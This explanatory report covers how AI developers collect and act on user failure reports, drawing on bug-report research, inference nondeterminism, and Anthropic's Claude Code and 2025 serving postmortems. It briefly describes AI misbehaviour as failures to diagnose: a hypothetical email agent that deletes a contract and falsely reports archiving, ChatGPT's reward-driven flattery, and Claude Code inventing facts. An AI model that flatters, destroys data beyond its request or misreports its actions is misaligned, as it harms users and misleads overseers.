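# Designing channels through which users report failures of deployed AI systems

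## What a failure report is and what happens to it

A failure report is one person's account of one occasion when an AI system did something wrong, with any attached evidence. The system may be a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that handles email, and the person tells the company behind it through a button, a form, an email or a public post. Software makers have collected bug reports through similar channels for decades. AI companies adopted most of the same tools and processes, but these fit AI systems imperfectly because the same request can get a different answer on the next try, and the cause of a failure may lie in the model's training rather than in a faulty line of code that an engineer can find.

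The reporter is the person who files the report, usually a user but sometimes someone else the system affected. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or product and could correct it. Many products also have a deployer, a company that builds its own service on another company's model, such as a bank whose support chat runs on a rented model.

### Failure, fault and report

Suppose a user of an email service asks its built-in agent to archive old newsletters. The agent deletes 312 messages, including a signed contract. The user types "your AI deleted my emails" into the feedback box.

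A failure is behaviour that a user or the developer judges wrong, harmful or contrary to the request, which here is the deletion. The fault is whatever made the agent delete instead of archive, and the report is the five words in the feedback box. The developer can correct only the fault, which the user did not see and which could be in almost any part of the product.

A deployed AI system has more parts than users tend to see. The model is the trained network that produces text and chooses actions. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or deployer, which the user normally doesn't read. Tools let the model take actions such as searching a mailbox or moving or deleting a message. Memory carries notes from earlier sessions into the present one. Serving software runs everything on the company's machines, sends each request to a server, trims long conversations and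 applies settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers.

If an email agent deletes messages it was asked to archive, the user would find the same messages missing whatever the cause. The model may have treated archiving and deleting as the same thing, or the deployer's system prompt may require it to keep mailboxes under a storage limit. The archive tool may have been moving messages to the bin since its last update. The agent's memory may hold an old note that this user likes newsletters deleted, or the serving software may have cut off the start of a long conversation, including the word "archive".

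Published cases involve several of these parts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes a bout of flattery in ChatGPT to a combination of training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. InfoQ (2025) reported that the poor answers users of Anthropic's Claude models complained about in late summer 2025 came from serving software alone. The causes were a misconfigured server, a compiler bug, and a routing error that, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to one model.

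A more complicated example comes from spring 2026, when users began to say that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaint to three separate faults. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped a caching change with a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Because each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The caching bug also led to two different complaints. Some users reported forgetfulness and repetition, others reported that their usage limits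 drained too fast, and Anthropic believes the bug caused both.

### The channels and what each one captures

Reporting channels differ mostly in how much of the trace they carry. A trace is the machine record of a session's messages, tool calls, settings, versions and times.

The easiest channel to use is the pair of thumbs under an answer, and a click often sends the developer more than a rating. When a user of Google's Gemini marks a response as bad, Google also receives the conversation and any personal content that Gemini fetched from connected apps, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. A reason and a written comment are optional. In ChatGPT, a thumbs-down leads to a list of issues that includes "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's help page on reporting content. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that a thumb in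 Claude stores the whole conversation for up to five years, but without raw content from connectors (links to outside services such as Google Drive) unless someone copied that content into the chat. This would be a serious problem for reports about an email agent, because the developer would see the request to archive newsletters but might not see the messages that the agent took for newsletters. Anthropic also separates the feedback from the user's identity before using it, which protects the user but presumably makes it hard to write back with a question.

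A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records whether a user liked an answer, which is a poor guide to some failures. OpenAI concluded that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the flattery. The email user might well give a thumbs-up to "Done, your newsletters are archived" before opening the folder. A rating without the transcript gives even less information. Claude Code's session-quality survey stores only the score, and users decide in a separate question whether Anthropic may look at the transcript.

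Report buttons and commands take more effort to use and usually deliver more evidence. Claude Code's /feedback command sends a copy of the full conversation, including code, and can also open an issue in a public repository, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. In newer versions, the agent can draft the report itself, for instance when a tool keeps failing or the user points out a mistake. According to Anthropic's documentation of the feature, this report includes a title, an area, details, the software version, the operating system, the model, the identifiers of recent requests and, if the user agrees, the transcript. Nothing leaves the user's machine until the user sends the report. Sending it straight from the pop-up card takes two key presses but omits the transcript, which the user can include only through the slower review screen.

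Google has a report button in Gmail and its other Workspace apps that would suit a report about the deleted contract almost perfectly, since it attaches the prompts, the emails and documents that Gemini used as context, and the response. But Google intends the button for reporting abuse such as spam, fraud and illegal content, and directs general complaints to a different pair of buttons. Feedback channels are also limited or turned off for some users. People with school accounts cannot add comments to a Gemini rating, and Anthropic turns /feedback off by default for customers who reach Claude Code's models through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock.

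In a help centre, users gather the details of a failure by hand. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* asks users who get past the virtual assistant to a human agent for the steps that led to the problem, the time and time zone, request identifiers, browser, operating system, device and type of network. For interface problems, support staff may also ask the user to record the browser's traffic while reproducing the problem. This is reasonable when a button does not respond, but users would not want to repeat a deletion. OpenAI's public web form, *Report Content*, is for policy violations and illegal content and asks for web addresses, which a user reporting a missing contract would not have.

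People outside the company can read reports made through public channels. On an issue tracker, an open list of problems with a product, other users can add their own cases and test each other's explanations, but the email user could hardly post the contents of a mailbox there. Social media reaches more people, but fewer kinds of failure get attention there. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that posts about ChatGPT's flattery spread because the behaviour affected nearly everyone and made funny or alarming screenshots; a dull failure that affects a small group stays invisible. They also examined outside incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit an entry, and the OECD's monitor, which collects news headlines. These mostly hold news events. One entry concerned the New Orleans police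 using facial recognition despite a ban, which gives a developer information about the department's conduct but little about how the software behaves. One user's lost contract would probably never appear in such a database, and if it did, the entry would have no trace.

### The path of a report

Someone first has to notice the failure. With agents this can take a while, because the user sees a positive summary while the damage is in another folder. The user then has to find a reporting channel and decide that filing a report is worth the trouble.

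Next, the company triages reports, a first sorting by validity (whether the event is a failure at all), severity (how bad the harm is or could become) and urgency (how soon someone must act). If the email service empties its bin after thirty days, for example, the deleted contract is urgent, and staff should restore the messages before they look for an explanation.

Staff then try to reproduce the failure by running the same request under the same conditions. They group the report with others that seem to have the same fault, though they may have to revise the grouping later. They route the report or the group to whoever can act on it, which for the email agent could be the deployer's engineers or the developer of the underlying model. If all goes well, the fault is corrected and the person who reported it then gets a reply.

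Real reports seldom move through these steps so neatly. Anthropic began investigating the complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and had trouble telling them from the normal variation in feedback. At first, neither the staff's own use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. The caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, helped to hide it. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and the fix went out on April 10. The last of the three faults remained until April 20. Anthropic replied by publishing an account of all three and resetting every subscriber's usage limits. It credited the people who had used /feedback or had posted specific, reproducible examples online.

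Developers can also correct a failure before they understand its cause. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version of ChatGPT on Friday, April 25, 2025. On Sunday night, it changed the system prompt in response to user feedback and internal signals. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about a day. OpenAI was still working out what had gone wrong in training after that.

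### What reports add to tests and monitoring

OpenAI had tested that model before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The release process had no test for flattery, so good scores were little evidence that the model didn't flatter users.

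Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the methods for finding failures, drawing on the company's own practice and its work with customers. Tests before release are repeatable and harm nobody, but they create false confidence when they do not resemble real use. Monitoring live systems covers real use at scale, but it lacks a ground truth because logs rarely contain the right answer. User feedback reveals problems that nobody anticipated and provides real examples, but it arrives only after the failure has harmed someone. It is also sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and users rarely explain why something failed.

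Much monitoring would miss the email case. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that look for harmful content and breaches of its usage policies, and a request to tidy a mailbox contains neither. The tool calls succeeded, so an error log would show no problem. A better monitor might compare what the agent told the user with the final state of the mailbox (Anthropic distinguishes these as transcript and outcome) and flag that the "archived" messages were in the bin. But only the user would know that one of them mattered far more than the other 311.

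A report can also give the developer access to a conversation it would otherwise not read. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the company's account of its 2025 serving bugs, Willison quotes the engineers' explanation that privacy controls limit their access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The controls kept them from the exchanges they needed to examine. Some analysis does not require reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, sorts batches of chats into clusters by type of use. But Dai and colleagues point out that a pool of all chats is different from a set that people submitted because something in them was wrong.

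Developers also use reports to improve testing. Anthropic advises teams to turn user-reported failures into test cases, and says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a great start. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process.

### When a report is actionable

A report is actionable when someone who did not see the failure can decide what to do next without asking the user for more information. Most reports don't meet this standard. A reader of "your AI deleted my emails", for example, cannot tell which session it concerns, what the user had asked for, whether the agent or a forgotten filter removed the messages, or whether they are still in the bin.

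With the trace attached, the same five words are enough. The trace shows a request to archive newsletters followed by 312 deletions, with times and versions, so the reader can restore the mail and pass the case to the engineers responsible for the agent. The reader still doesn't know why the agent deleted anything, but the definition doesn't require that. Whether a report meets the definition does depend on who is reading it. A trace that lets the email company's support staff recover the contract may not be enough for an engineer at the model's developer if the email company has kept its system prompt out of the trace.

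## What developers need and what reporters supply

A report such as "Your AI deleted my emails" leaves out nearly everything an engineer would want to know. A survey of conventional software projects gives reason to doubt that users omit these details mainly because they don't know what to write, so a page of instructions may not solve the problem.

In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010) questioned developers and bug reporters from three open-source projects: Apache (server software), Eclipse (a programming environment) and Mozilla (the Firefox browser). Bettenburg, Just and colleagues first presented the results in 2008, in a shorter paper with the same title.

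### How the survey worked

The team emailed 872 developers who had each taken on at least 50 bug reports, and 1,354 reporters who had each filed at least 25 and were responsible for fixing none. They received replies from 156 developers and 310 reporters.

The questionnaire took about five minutes and listed sixteen items that a report can contain, such as the product's name, the steps to reproduce the failure, a stack trace (the list of functions a program was running when it crashed) and a test case (a small, self-contained input or program that triggers the failure). Developers ticked every item they had ever used to fix a bug, then up to three that had helped most. Reporters ticked every item they had ever provided, then up to three that were hardest to provide, then up to three that they thought mattered most to developers.

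The team discarded any response whose top three included an item the respondent had not ticked in the longer list, which left 130 developers and 215 reporters. The rule makes sense for developers, who can't be helped most by something they have never used. It is harder to defend for reporters, if the team applied it to them in the same way. A reporter who had never managed to write a test case might well call it the hardest item, and the rule would discard that answer as inconsistent. The check removed 31% of the reporters and 17% of the developers, so the survey may have lost some of the people who found reporting hardest.

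An item's importance is the share of developers who put it in their top three, counting only those who had used it. Its difficulty is the share of reporters who ranked it among the hardest to provide, counting only those who had ever provided it. The table gives the figures that Bettenburg and colleagues printed for ten of the sixteen items.

| Item | Importance to developers | Difficulty for reporters | Reporters who thought it among the most relevant |
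|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 83% | 51% | 78% |
| Stack trace | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| Test case | 51% | 75% | 43% |
| Observed behaviour | 33% | 2% | 33% |
| Screenshot | 26% | 8% | 5% |
| Expected behaviour | 22% | 3% | 22% |
| Code example | 14% | 43% | 9% |
| Version | 12% | 1% | 12% |
| Operating system | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Component | 3% | 22% | 4% |

The three items developers valued most were all fairly hard for reporters to supply. Reporters also struggled to name the component, the part of the program at fault, and several said they often had no way of locating it, but developers hardly cared about this item.

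### Three correlations

To compare the two groups, the team used rank correlation, which measures how far two lists put the same things in the same order. For Spearman's version, one sorts the sixteen items by one measure, sorts them again by another, and takes the difference *d* between each item's two positions. If no items tie, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of items. It is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated orders give a value near 0.

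The correlation between what developers use and what reporters provide was 0.321. What developers find most helpful had almost no correlation with what reporters provide (−0.035), but a correlation of 0.839 with what reporters believe to be most relevant.

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.839 means that an item is typically between two and three places from its position on the other list. At 0.321 the distance is over five places, and at −0.035 it is between six and seven, about what one would get by shuffling the items at random. With only sixteen items, a random shuffle produces a coefficient at least as far from zero as 0.321 more than a fifth of the time, so one should not make much of the difference between 0.321 and −0.035, though 0.839 is well above both.

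The reports could still be useful despite the correlation of zero, because steps to reproduce came first both in what developers found helpful and in what reporters provided. The two rankings differed further down. Nearly all reporters had given the product and operating system, which developers seldom found most helpful, and only a few had given stack traces, code examples or test cases. Part of this mismatch presumably comes from the form, because the trackers made fields such as product and operating system mandatory.

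The 0.839 is the important result for anyone designing a channel, because it shows that these reporters mostly knew what developers wanted. For example, 43% of them ranked test cases among the three most relevant items, but few had ever supplied one, and of those who had, three-quarters ranked test cases among the hardest items to supply. Asking such people for a test case would tell them something they already know. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the mismatch largely to a lack of tools, and some of the reporters' comments fit that view. One wanted reporting to be "more like recording a macro", and another wanted a tracker that would show which actions had led to the problem. Stack traces were often in log files, which experienced Eclipse users knew about and others did not.

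Instructions to reporters are still of some use. Developers ranked screenshots fifth in importance, but reporters guessed they would be twelfth. Since screenshots are easy to take, one line on the form asking for them might be enough to fix this.

### What slowed developers down

The survey also asked developers which problems in reports had delayed them most, scored in the same way as importance. Errors in the steps to reproduce scored 79%, incomplete information 74%, wrongly described behaviour 48% and errors in test cases 38%. Incomplete information was also by far the most common problem. One developer wrote that "the biggest causes of delay are not wrong information, but absent information", although by these scores wrong steps cause just as much delay when they occur.

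Poor writing mattered much less. Non-technical language scored 19% and bad grammar 16%, which is encouraging for a channel that has to serve people who are not engineers. However, several developers said they put off bugs with complicated steps, and one would spend more than about an hour setting up a test only if the bug was quite serious.

Reporters made mistakes even in simple fields. At Eclipse, 205 reports filed under Windows turned out to belong under Linux. Errors in stack traces were rare, which the team attributes to people copying and pasting them. Copied records don't depend on anyone's memory, which is a second reason to let software collect evidence, besides saving reporters work.

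### How far the results reach

The survey covered only experienced people who chose to answer, which limits how well its results apply to AI products. A reporter who has filed 25 bugs has had plenty of practice at learning what developers want, which a first-time chatbot user lacks. The correlation of 0.839 would probably be lower for first-time users, so instructions might help them more than they would have helped Mozilla's regulars. But newcomers are unlikely to find a test case easier to write than those regulars did.

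The correlations are also based entirely on self-reports, and the question about supply covered anything people had *ever* provided. Someone who included steps to reproduce in one report out of thirty counts as a provider, so the survey is weak evidence of what a typical report contains. Davies and Roper examined 1,600 actual reports from Eclipse, Firefox, Apache and Facebook's programming interface. According to the summary by Mohamad Yusop, Grundy and Vasa in *Reporting Usability Defects*, observed behaviour was the most common item, followed by expected behaviour and steps to reproduce. Those are the same three items that the surveyed reporters said they provided most.

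Besides the survey, Zimmermann's team examined a sample of 150,000 bugs from the three projects and found that developers fixed those with stack traces sooner. This fits the survey's ranking, though crashes that leave stack traces may simply be easier to fix.

Developers on the three projects did not all want the same things. Apache developers relied more on test cases than the others did, and few of them thought steps to reproduce were especially important. Mozilla is also unevenly represented in the pooled figures, with 153 of the 215 reporters but only 61 of the 130 developers. The team repeated the comparison for each project and found a similar mismatch each time, so the general result holds, but a company would benefit from asking its own engineers what they need before copying another list.

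Replication has been patchy. *Quality of Bug Reports in Eclipse*, an earlier paper by Bettenburg, Just and colleagues on Eclipse alone, gives much the same ranking, but it adds no independent support because it describes early replies to the same survey. The team also declined to extend its findings to closed-source software, where reports rarely include stack traces.

Laukkanen and Mäntylä (2011), in *Survey Reproduction of Defect Reporting in Industrial Software Development*, took up that question with developers at six industrial organisations, where 74 of 142 completed the survey. Developers again rated steps to reproduce and observed behaviour as highly important, along with three items missing from the original list: the part of the application, its configuration, and its operating data. Configuration and data are close to what an AI developer would call settings and inputs. Because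 the replication surveyed only developers, it cannot confirm that reporters know what developers want. Its conclusions are also less favourable to reporters than the original study's: many lack the technical knowledge or the interest to write good reports. Laukkanen and Mäntylä recommend automating part of the work. If reporters lack interest, better tools will help only as far as they reduce the effort of reporting.

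The 2016 survey by Mohamad Yusop and colleagues is probably the closest of these to the situation with AI. It dealt with usability defects, failures that users find unintended and unpleasant even though the program may not have crashed or shown an error. Developers often neglect reports of these defects because they don't understand the problem or don't accept that it is one. The team analysed 147 responses from people who report or fix such defects. Reporters again usually supplied observed results, expected results and steps. Developers most wanted the "cause of the problem", which reporters ranked the hardest item to give. The survey used this phrase, a little misleadingly, to mean what the user was doing at the time and the grounds for calling the result a problem. About half the reporters said they could explain a fault in the design, and only about a quarter pointed to a usability principle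 that the design had broken.

Developers can still get information missing from a report if they have a way to ask the reporter for it. *Information needs in bug reports* (Breu, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) examined the questions people asked in 600 Mozilla and Eclipse reports and concluded that users do more than file the first description. Such exchanges are easy in open bug trackers but not through many AI feedback buttons.

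### What AI practitioners had trouble with

In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe what happened when AI teams tried to act on what users told them. They interviewed twelve practitioners at nine companies, all of whom had asked users to look for biased or otherwise harmful behaviour in AI products, including image search, translation, recommendation systems and early chatbots. The study is small and predates today's AI agents. All the participants worked in the United States, and most of the users they described had been recruited for the purpose.

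Some practitioners made complaints that would have been familiar at Mozilla, such as that users had misunderstood what the team wanted or had left out the detail and context it needed to act. Seven of the twelve practitioners said it was hard to get usable findings from the reports. One, who worked on image search, noted that users don't always try small changes to a query, even though changing a single word can produce very different results. If a user reports only one bad search, the team has little idea how widespread the failure is.

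Eight participants wanted better ways to guide users, but six worried that guidance would teach users to think like the team and miss the same problems. One gave the example of asking whether an output is biased against Asians or women. That question is specific, but it is also leading, unlike an engineer's request for a software version.

Other difficulties have no real counterpart in the open-source survey. A practitioner working on recommendations said that when people flagged a result as stereotypical, the team could not think of remedies without knowing *why* they saw it that way. Another worked on language products whose developers did not speak the language in question, so they might not have recognised an offending sentence even when shown it. Reports were also hard to combine. One participant explained that in ordinary labelling work, a team excludes a person who keeps disagreeing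 with everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who noticed the harm.

Colleagues and managers still wanted numbers. When one practitioner offered a complicated story instead of a percentage, a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". Yet five participants had gone to users partly to collect quotations that would persuade their organisations to act, and one said that business owners responded better to users' bad experiences than to data scientists' graphs.

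The participants also helped to design a report template during the sessions. One field covers how to reproduce the observation and has room for a video, but most of the fields concern the harm: who suffers it, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, why it is objectionable and how severe it is. Bug trackers usually have fields for only some of this information.

### What software can record and what only the user knows

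An AI developer therefore needs two kinds of information. Its engineers need the inputs, the versions and settings, and ideally a case they can run again. The developer also needs to know the harm, the circumstances and what the system seemed to be trying to do, and a user is more likely to begin with these. The user in the email example would talk about the contract and might add that the agent had lied. This contrast is partly an inference, since Deng and colleagues interviewed practitioners and did not measure what ordinary users write.

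Software can supply most of the engineering information in a report. In the open-source survey, steps to reproduce were the most valuable item, but also one of the hardest to provide because reporters had to remember what they had clicked. An attached trace removes the need to remember, so it more or less provides the macro recorder that the reporter wished for.

The same record can include versions and settings, which deserve more attention than the 12% developers gave version in the table. One Mozilla developer hardly needed the hardware or operating system because most bugs appeared on every platform. But without a version or date, it would have been much harder to tell which of the three staggered Claude Code faults a report described.

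Automatic records cannot fill every gap. A person who receives an insulting email written by somebody else's agent has no session to attach. Even a complete trace shows only that the failure happened once. Someone still has to produce a repeatable case, the AI equivalent of a test case, and the developer should do most of that work.

The user has to supply the rest. Suppose the user had asked the agent to "clean up my newsletters" and it had deleted them. The trace would look the same whether the user wanted them deleted or moved to a folder. It also wouldn't show that the user needed the signed contract the next morning. On the claim that the agent lied, the trace can show that the agent reported archiving after it had called the delete tool, but only the user can say what they did because they believed that report.

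People seem to find at least some of this information easy to provide. In the open-source survey, only 3% of the reporters who had given expected behaviour ranked it among the hardest items, and only 2% of those who had given observed behaviour did so. The usability survey found that explaining why a result is wrong is harder. A user can write "I wanted them archived" without help, but one team that Deng and colleagues describe had to hold focus groups before it understood why its language products made some users uncomfortable.

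## Why AI failures are hard to reproduce

Developers of ordinary software often fail to reproduce what their users report. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) examined 188,319 reports from six projects: desktop Firefox, Firefox for Android, Eclipse, MediaWiki (the software that runs Wikipedia), Moodle (a platform for online courses) and the products of a Vancouver company that makes mobile apps. Developers had marked 32,124 of the reports, or 17%, as non-reproducible at least once. The share ranged from 4% at the company to 28% at desktop Firefox. Part of the 17% is probably due to neglect rather than failed attempts, because Firefox's tracker automatically gives this label to reports that nobody has commented on for a long time. Without desktop Firefox, the share is 11%.

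The team then sorted 1,643 of these reports by the reason nobody could reproduce them. In 45% of cases, another fix had already removed the failure, sometimes without anyone knowing which one. Differences between the user's and the developer's environments, such as a browser extension, accounted for 24%, missing information for 14%, and disagreements about what the software was supposed to do for 12%. Only 3% of the reports described failures that came and went at random. These shares are approximate because one author did the final sorting and 643 of the reports came from the one company.

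Developers later marked only 3% of the reports labeled non-reproducible as fixed. The team read 120 of those fixed reports and found that about two-thirds had led to a change in the code. The paper also describes a security hole at Facebook that let anyone post on other people's walls. Engineers had rejected the finder's report because it lacked the detail they needed to reproduce the problem.

With AI systems, failures that come and go at random must make up far more than 3%. Much of the environment is also on the developer's side, where the user cannot see it and it may change between requests.

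### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an unusual draw early on can change everything after it. For an agent, a few draws may decide whether it calls the archive tool or the delete tool. If it wrongly picks the delete tool 2% of the time, an engineer who tries the user's request five times has a 90% chance of never seeing the failure.

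A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same answer, but in practice it does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, so a user's answer can depend very slightly on how busy the service is.

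The lab asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions of the rewritten routines.

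Exact repetition is possible only on a system that someone has set up for it, and most users' sessions did not run on one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that more precise arithmetic substantially reduced the differences in output. The problem was worst in reasoning models, because a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought. New chips, drivers and software libraries can also change the results, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). The correction in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) narrows the gap between number formats but does not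 guarantee identical output.

The product may also have changed since the failure. A developer can replace the model, edit the system prompt or alter a default without the user noticing. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Claude Code user who asked Anthropic to "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed." Users can also miss announcements. Anthropic announced in a dialog box that it had lowered the reasoning effort, but one Hacker News user learned of the change only after the output got worse, and lost perhaps a day of work.

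Long sessions and memory also make failures hard to reproduce, because users tend to report the last exchange when the cause may be an instruction from two hours before or a note saved last month. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of systems in which several AI agents work together, found that which failure occurs depends on the history of the run as well as the task. An engineer who types the user's last message into a fresh chat leaves out that history and may not reproduce the failure.

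Tools connect an agent to things that keep changing. A web page that misled the agent on Monday may have new text by Wednesday. In the email example, the engineer cannot start from the same mailbox because the agent has removed 312 messages from it. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on testing agents, describes the typical agent failure as a whole path of model calls, tool calls and routing decisions that rerunning the agent rarely repeats.

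Finally, companies run experiments that give different users different versions of a product. The reporter and the engineer may then be using different versions without knowing it, which is part of what happened at Anthropic in spring 2026.

### The Claude Code faults of spring 2026

Anthropic had a reason for each of the three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code. It switched from high to medium effort because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the interface seemed frozen, and in the company's tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. The caching change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. The length limits were meant to shorten the output of Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be wordy.

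| Change | In force | Models affected | What it took to notice the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Work hard enough for the lower effort to matter |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A session left idle for over an hour, without the display change that usually hid the bug |
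| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A broader set of tests than the company ran before release |

The faults began on different dates and affected users under different conditions, so the complaints looked like one vague decline. Someone who kept the default effort and returned to a session on April 2 after an hour away could have encountered two of the faults at once. A colleague who had set the effort to high and never paused for an hour would have encountered none until April 16, and might well have told the first user that the product was fine.

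None of the three changes was active in the current version between April 10 and April 16, yet *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread dissatisfaction on April 14. Complaints lag behind their causes, and some users may not have installed the corrected version. Something else may also have been wrong.

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff use of the product. Test sessions presumably seldom sit idle for an hour. Many employees were also using a version for testing new features, and a message-queue experiment was running only on the company's internal servers. Switching to the public version did not reliably expose the bug, because an unrelated change to how the product displayed the model's thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff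 will use the exact version customers have.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the length limits. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits immediately.

Anthropic credits the diagnosis to sessions users submitted through /feedback and to public examples, which included conditions missing from the staff's own sessions. Reviewing the code could also have revealed the bug. When engineers later ran their review tool on the faulty caching change, it found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, but not with Opus 4.6.

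### An outside analysis of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, who posted an analysis of her saved Claude Code sessions on GitHub. According to Claw Times, which summarises reporting by The Register, the analysis covered 6,852 sessions with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's thinking. The average number of files the agent read before making an edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2. An automatic check for whether the agent stopped early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission had caught nothing before March 8, then was triggered about ten times a day through the end of March.

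Laurenzo linked the decline to the model thinking less. Cherny objected that part of the apparent drop in thinking was a measurement error. Anthropic had stopped showing the model's thinking in the interface, which also kept it out of the transcripts on users' machines, so anyone measuring thinking from those files would find less of it even if the model thought as much as before. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the counts of file reads or failed checks, which do not depend on visible thinking.

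Anthropic's later findings showed that Laurenzo's explanation was partly right. The lower default effort did make the model think less, and it arrived four days before the check first went off. With the caching bug, the model still did its thinking but then lost it. That bug started on March 26, too late to explain most of what happened that month, and the length limits arrived after the analysis had appeared. Laurenzo had also dated a drop of about 67% in thinking to late February, before any of the three changes. Hidden thinking may account for that drop, as may "adaptive thinking", introduced on February 9, which lets the model decide how long to think. Anthropic's account does not list adaptive thinking among the faults.

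Some evidence suggests that adaptive thinking did cause trouble. In a later comment, bcherny reported reading five transcripts that a user had submitted and then identified by their feedback numbers. The company's records showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The model had done no thinking on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep thinking were correct. bcherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off for now. One user replied that this made a huge difference, and another that the results were just as poor. Neither gave a number of runs, so an engineer can learn much less from their replies than from the five transcripts.

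### The serving faults of summer 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the previous summer, but with faults in the serving software. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how, from August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Routing was "sticky", so if one message went to the wrong server, the next ones in the conversation probably would too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Customers who reached the same model through Google's cloud were almost untouched, with fewer than 0.0004% of requests affected, so an engineer testing there could have sent many requests without seeing the failure.

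A second fault, a misconfigured server, put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which made it easy to recognise. The third was much harder to find. To save time, the software used an approximate method to pick the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one. Whether this happened depended on the batch size, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it in August, believing they had fixed the cause.

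The 2026 faults were easier to reproduce once someone knew the steps, such as leaving a session idle for an hour. The compiler bug had no steps that a user could follow. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 but never reproduced it in Sonnet 4, where it reversed the change anyway as a precaution. This seems the right decision when a change is easy to undo and the complaints are credible.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline in both years. In 2025 this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, as the passage quoted by Willison explains, so a test that scores only the final result may miss it. Privacy controls made the faults harder to diagnose because engineers could not freely read unreported chats, which might have shown what the faults had in common. Users who complained on social media without sharing the chat described a symptom but gave engineers no record of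 the conversation. Anthropic also had no good way to connect online complaints with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately suspected the traffic change made that day. In its *Model output quality* (2025) incident log, the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

Afterwards, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. That should help with misrouted requests, but it might not have caught the caching bug half a year later, which occurred only when a session in one particular product had been idle.

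### Replaying the trace

An engineer with a saved trace can start from a record of what the model did instead of guessing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares an agent's recorded observations, reasoning steps and tool calls to the execution traces that programmers use to debug ordinary software. An AI trace is less complete than an ordinary execution trace because it doesn't show what the model would do on another try. The engineer has to run the model again to learn that.

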